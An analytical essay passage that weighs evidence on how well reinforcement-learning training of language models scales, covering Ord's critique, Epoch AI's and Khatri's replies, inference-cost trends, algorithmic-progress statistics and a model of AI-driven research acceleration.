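DeepSeek's figures give a slightly smaller effect because the answers started at 500 tokens rather than zero. If compute is proportional to tokens, going from 800 steps to 8,000 took about 50 times the compute, so the slope falls by about 40%. Even if the slope halved, that would explain only the difference between RL and an ideal method that scaled as well as pre-training, not the factor of three in the exponent that Ord's chain of estimates requires.

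Jacob guessed that RL would scale worse than pre-training by a power of 1.5 to 2, not 3. Matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute, instead of 1,000,000 times. He reasoned partly that developers had increased RL compute faster than they had improved the training problems, because compute was so cheap at first. As RL compute becomes expensive, they have more reason to spend on data, which should reduce overfitting and improve the scaling slope.

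A developer could also make RL more efficient by capping the length of answers, but long answers are part of what RL is meant to produce. Khatri and colleagues found that raising the cap from 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score.

### Whether RL raises the ceiling

Another reader objected that Ord had compared the curves only where they were still rising. Extra inference compute eventually stops helping, and RL may raise the level at which it stops. The reader asked whether Grok 4's base model, given 100 times the inference compute, would match Grok 4.

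Ord replied that he had already credited RL with making longer chains of thought useful, and that his concern was the cost of those longer answers at every use. The price of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). Ord conceded that the line in his conclusion saying RL training was nearing its effective limit came across more strongly than he had intended.

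The reply addresses the cost but not the exchange rate. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that inference is often the cheaper route for tasks a model can already solve, but adds that RL makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference compute. Those tasks have no exchange rate, and a line fitted to AIME scores between 20% and 80% does not apply to them.

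How often this happens is harder to establish. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, RL raised single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On mathematics benchmarks, the RL-trained model usually solved fewer problems than the base model within 1,024 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. These results suggest that RL does most to expand the range of problems a model can solve on tasks where the base model starts out weak, although repeated sampling cannot settle what a longer chain of thought could reach.

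### How much depends on the method

Ord's calculation treats the return on RL compute as a fact about RL. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing how far it depends on the training method, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted each run with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ).

R is the share of held-out problems the model answers correctly, R₀ is its starting value, and C is the RL compute. A is the ceiling R approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply R climbs. With B = 2, close to the value for their best method, a ninefold increase in compute, from a third of C_mid to three times C_mid, takes the model from 10% to 90% of its eventual gain. Further compute can add only the remaining 10%.

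That is a much smaller increase than the four tenfold steps on OpenAI's o3 chart. The settings differ, since Khatri and colleagues trained a small model repeatedly on the same 53,000 mathematics problems. But the comparison raises the possibility that OpenAI's line combines several curves, with improvements in method or data raising the maximum achievable performance along the way.

Some changes of method did raise the ceiling. The most striking was computing the model's last layer at 32-bit precision, which increased the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, with an error margin of about 0.02. During RL, one set of chips generates answers and another updates the model, and their software assigns slightly different probabilities to the same token. The training formula uses the ratio of those probabilities, so small mismatches disturb it. Higher precision reduces these mismatches. According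 to the fitted curve, no amount of extra compute would have taken the uncorrected run above 0.52, so this algorithmic innovation can't be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain.

The size of the benefit depends on the rest of the method, though. When Khatri and colleagues removed the correction from their finished recipe, ScaleRL, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, but the correction still helped a larger model, Llama-4 Scout. Most other choices, such as how to average the training signal over answers, affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling more than they affected the ceiling itself. Runs with larger batches of problems did worse early on but ended higher, so a developer who compared methods only on short runs could choose the wrong one. The base model also mattered, as Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

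The curves also predicted well how a run would continue. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the later scores followed it closely.

In its 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI uses these results to argue that his estimate of the returns to RL is out of date. ScaleRL's curve has more than twice the slope of the curve for GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero. If OpenAI had doubled its slope since o3, Ord's 10,000-fold increase in compute would shrink to a hundredfold one, and RL would scale as well as inference. Epoch AI thinks considerable improvement is likely, because OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when it was a tiny part of the total. It also objects that Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts without numbers. Both criticisms seem right, but the evidence for a better slope at the frontier is indirect.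 Khatri and colleagues worked at a far smaller scale than o1 or o3, and their comparison mixes steeper slopes with higher performance ceilings.

### How far the curves can be extended

Several groups in 2026 preferred a straight line on a logarithmic axis to an S-curve. Shen and colleagues used a straight line for chess, and Meta reported log-linear gains for its Muse Spark model. A straight line has no ceiling, so the choice of curve greatly affects forecasts.

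Cheng and colleagues tested both forms by fitting them to the first 200 steps of two training runs and then continuing to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. Afterwards, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The run trained on mathematics and code began to level off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

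They proved, for a simplified model of training, that both forms closely approximate the same process over a limited range. A good straight-line fit therefore does not show that the ceiling is far away. This counts against confident forecasts in either direction. Researchers have checked these laws up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but Ord's conclusion depends on extending a line by a factor of a million.

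### The record since October 2025

Ord expected compute to contribute less to AI progress, and he said in the discussion that he thought progress would slow, though this was not his main claim. Progress has not slowed so far on the broadest public measure, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

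When Ord published his essay, GPT-5 Pro had the top score, about 150. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174, which was five points above the previous record and also above the trend for reasoning models, but they cautioned that it was a single data point. The two scores come from different editions of the index, so the 24-point rise in under 13 months is approximate, but it is clearly faster than 14 points a year.

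This is evidence against a general slowdown. It is much weaker evidence about RL, because the index scores each model without recording its base model, RL compute or answer length, all of which can change between releases. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, the previous record holder, credited years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

Timing doesn't identify the cause either. In another analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and said only that it "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argued in November 2026 that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar factor, about two, only in late 2025. The index is consistent with both explanations for this later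 change. Some observers attribute it to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suggested that it could be the same boost from large-scale RL, a year later.

Comparing scores across fields gives a little more evidence about whether RL caused the gains. Epoch AI cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, as one would expect if RL on checkable problems were responsible. Progress is uneven even among checkable tasks. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software. Better pre-training data for mathematics could also produce that result.

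Longer answers make the effect of RL compute even harder to isolate. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 also came first on a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, and generated 275 million tokens across nine sets of tests, almost four times the median. Some of its lead may therefore come from inference scaling. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test checkpoints from a single training run, using the same number of tokens for each.

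## How to count longer reasoning

Whether reasoning training saves money depends on how much people use the model. As an illustration with round numbers, suppose a base model costs T to train and S to run over its lifetime. The developer can improve it in two ways. Reasoning training costs another 1% of T and improves the model as much as ten times the pre-training would, but makes answers 30 times as long. (The tenfold gain is Ho and Berg's central estimate, and the 30-fold length comes from Claude's results on MATH, so the two figures describe different tests.) The other way is to spend 10T on pre-training. If the developer divides the increase evenly between a larger model and more text, the model becomes √10, or about 3.16, times as large, and the cost per token rises by about the same factor.

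The totals are equal when

1.01T + 30S = 10T + 3.16S,

which gives S ≈ 0.335T.

| Lifetime running cost of the base model (S) | Total with reasoning | Total with the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1T | 4.0T | 10.3T |
| 0.335T | 11.1T | 11.1T |
| 1T | 31.0T | 13.2T |
| 3T | 91.0T | 19.5T |

Reasoning uses less compute than the larger model when S is below about a third of T, and more above that. This break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If answers became only 12 times as long, roughly the difference between GPT-4o and R1, the break-even point would be about T. If users needed long reasoning for one question in ten and the model answered the rest at its usual length, it would be about 12T, because the larger model uses more compute on every question.

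### Why Ord expects the bill to persist

Ord estimated that RL gives poor returns. He concluded from this that most further gains from reasoning training would need orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens per query, and that deployment costs would rise accordingly.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online question-and-answer session, Ord said that rising inference costs would limit both developers' ability to serve their best models and customers' ability to afford them. He expected compute scaling to become perhaps half as important to AI progress as it had been since 2020, with an appreciable slowdown in 2027 or later. He added that a benchmark that ignores cost might not show the problem, because scores can keep rising while each extra point becomes far more expensive.

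Ord's most direct evidence comes from agents, models that use tools to work through long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. The best models' horizon has doubled about every four months since 2023. In an essay on the costs of AI agents, Ord used METR's data to estimate what these longer tasks cost, and found that the cost might be growing faster than the horizon. For some models, the cost per hour of human work replaced was already close to what a person would charge. But he said in the thread that the limited data gave him only weak evidence of a noisy trend.

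Rising costs would matter less if the work were also becoming more valuable. Ben West, another participant, pointed out that a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much, and cited an OpenAI chart in which compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. Ord suspected that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could buy, rather than the reverse. That is a good response to the chart, but it doesn't address West's main point about the value of longer tasks. Neither offered data on how a model's value changes with its abilities.

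### The falling cost of a fixed capability

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepted that long answers cost money every time a model is used but doubted that they would stay expensive. It estimated very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Developers distil large models into smaller ones, train models to reason more concisely, and make each token cheaper to generate, while newer chips provide more computation per dollar.

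Epoch AI's example was FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%, and that December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were nearly three times as expensive, so the total cost fell only to about a third. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold in a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range. At the top of the range, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

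This doesn't contradict Ord's data on agents, which covered models that were the best available when they came out. Last year's capability gets cheaper each year, but always using the best model may still get more expensive. Falling prices also don't necessarily move the break-even calculation in reasoning's favour. If the cost of each answer fell fivefold while use grew fivefold, S would stay the same.

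Epoch AI acknowledged that the decline might slow, because very small models may be unable to do general agentic work however well developers distil them. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, which could exaggerate the trend. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that inference became about three times as efficient each year, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) proposes distillation from ever-better frontier models as the main explanation for this gain. If that is right, Epoch AI can't treat falling prices as independent of progress at the frontier, because a slowdown there would eventually slow the fall in prices too.

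### Larger tasks and more spending per task

Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argued that people were confusing two reasons why running models costs more. Suppose a person charges $100 for an hour's work and a model does the same job for $5. If a newer model does a ten-hour job for $50, it still costs 5% of what the person would charge. If it instead costs $50 to succeed at a harder one-hour job, that is 50% of what the person would charge.

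Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts only the second case as inference scaling. That kind of gain brings the model's cost closer to the person's, and once the model costs as much as the person, it is no longer worth using. The ten-hour job doesn't narrow that gap, so developers could repeat that gain without making AI less competitive with human labour.

Greenblatt expects a model's time horizon to grow in proportion to its budget at first, as a person's does, and then level off, with better models staying on the proportional part of the curve for longer. He suspected that most progress in 2025 came from extending this proportional part. One likely exception was the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where some of the key advances probably came from using much more compute relative to human cost, and using it well. But he invented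 the data in his charts to illustrate what he expected.

Ord replied with curves based on METR's measurements, which supported Greenblatt on one point. At low budgets, some models' horizons grew with about the fifth power of spending, so doubling the budget would make the horizon 32 times as long, a much better return than Greenblatt had assumed. But newer models were not consistently better value. The curves for OpenAI's models crossed, so each was cheaper at some task lengths and more expensive at others, except for o1-preview, which was worse throughout. Ord also noticed that the budget at which a model gives the best value could rise from one model to the next, even per hour of human work. That would be inference scaling in Greenblatt's sense, though Ord said he wasn't sure what to make of it.

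Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show what an agent has achieved if someone stops it early, not what it could achieve if it planned for a small budget. An agent that leaves an essential step until late, as GPT-5 does, scores much worse at low budgets than it could. Ord agreed. The curves therefore can't establish how much newer models have improved at a given cost.

Later work has the same difficulty. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that newer generations of models improved mainly by solving more tasks, and solving them more reliably, rather than by becoming more efficient. This fits Greenblatt's emphasis on new tasks, but the paper measures tokens, not cost relative to a person. It also scores each run as zero until the run first reached its final score, so its curves too reflect agents that did not plan for a small budget.

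*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reports sharply diminishing returns to inference compute on METR's time horizon, but it relies on Ord's analysis, so it isn't independent support. It does point out that a company's bill can also rise because it does more tasks while spending the same on each. Ord is right that the total bill grows with every user and query, but those users also bring in revenue. The limit on progress is the cost of a task relative to its value. In a later post, Ord asked whether a model gains as much from ten times the tokens as a person does from ten times as long. If it gains less, the model's cost will be a growing share of the human cost as tasks get longer, even at a constant price per token.

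### How progress statistics classify reasoning

How researchers count reasoning training can considerably change their estimates of algorithmic progress. An analysis from December 2025 estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability was falling about 60-fold a year, far faster than the usual estimate of threefold. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, its author found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast this minimum fell. The weighted average was 57-fold a year and the median 16-fold. The author used reasoning models' scores at their highest effort setting but counted almost only pre-training compute, so the compute used to generate the extra tokens was left out.

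Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on the index with thinking on and 41 with it off, on the same training compute. Turning thinking on therefore makes the model's training look more efficient.

The author's own comparison of two Qwen models supports the same conclusion. With thinking on, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B, although it was trained with about a tenth of the compute. But it cost more to use because it wrote many more tokens at a similar price per token. Reasoning can't explain all of the tenfold saving in training compute, since the two base models were also very close in ability.

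A critic in the discussion objected that training compute used to be a good proxy for the cost of a result, but stops being one when inference compute can replace it. The author compared reasoning to the transformer, which later models were also more likely to use, and argued that algorithmic progress means adopting better methods. The author conceded that trading training compute for inference compute might make the comparison unfair, but thought this mattered little because most tasks cost little in absolute terms. In one study, a language model developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic replied that costs do matter for the most demanding tasks that are economically useful today.

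The critic has the better case on cost, since developers who adopted the transformer did not have to make every answer 30 times as long. The 60-fold figure is also uncertain because the rates for individual score levels ran from about twofold to 30,000-fold, and the author's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. But the comparison with the transformer is still useful because the transformer's benefit also depends on how much compute a developer uses, a point neither of them discussed.

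In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues retrained older architectures with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to frontier scale. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Two changes whose benefit grows with scale contributed a factor of 2,700: the transformer replaced an older design called the LSTM, and developers found a better balance between model size and training data. Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6.

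*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* gives an example of why this makes the statistics hard to interpret. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale, a developer who switched to transformers in 2018 and then only built bigger models would seem to have made another tenfold algorithmic improvement without changing the algorithm. The extra gain requires both the transformer and the added compute, so no calculation can assign it to either one alone. The two-by-two table for MATH shows the same problem for reasoning.

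Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used three categories instead of two in a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls. Developers can move along an existing scaling curve by spending more, shift the curve with better methods, or change what they scale. Amodei guessed that shifts in the curve added up to about a fourfold gain a year. Reasoning training belongs in his third category. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* also lists it among changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'", but disputes Amodei's fourfold figure. That rate would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. The post argues that this is implausible and largely the result of double counting.

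Treating longer reasoning as a third category is more accurate, and it still allows for ordinary algorithmic progress within the new kind of scaling. For example, ScaleRL's improvements on GRPO would count as a shift in the RL curve. But a third category doesn't provide the single rate of efficiency growth that many forecasting models require.

### Forecasts of self-accelerating research

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows how much can depend on that rate. The paper models a feedback loop in which AI systems do more and more of the research that improves AI, and asks whether progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. For that to happen, AI has to take over new research tasks quickly enough, and it also has to do more work per unit of inference compute on the tasks it has already taken over. The second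 condition is

r = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research effort) > 1.

Tadepalli's central estimate is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, barely above the threshold. The rates are logarithmic, so a rate of 0.92 is about 2.5-fold growth in efficiency a year.

That figure is a weighted average of four estimates that differ by an order of magnitude. The highest, 1.17, comes from the fall in inference prices and would give r = 1.36 on its own. The lowest, 0.09, is the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gain that doesn't depend on scale, and would give r = 0.10. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. That share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome,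 compared with 24% for the other five inputs together.

Reasoning training can affect both conditions. It counts as capability if it lets AI do a new research task. On a task that AI could already do, a better answer counts as greater efficiency only if the improvement is worth the extra tokens. A forecaster who used the 60-fold estimate here would count the better answers but not the extra tokens, and would get r = 4.8 instead of 1.07.
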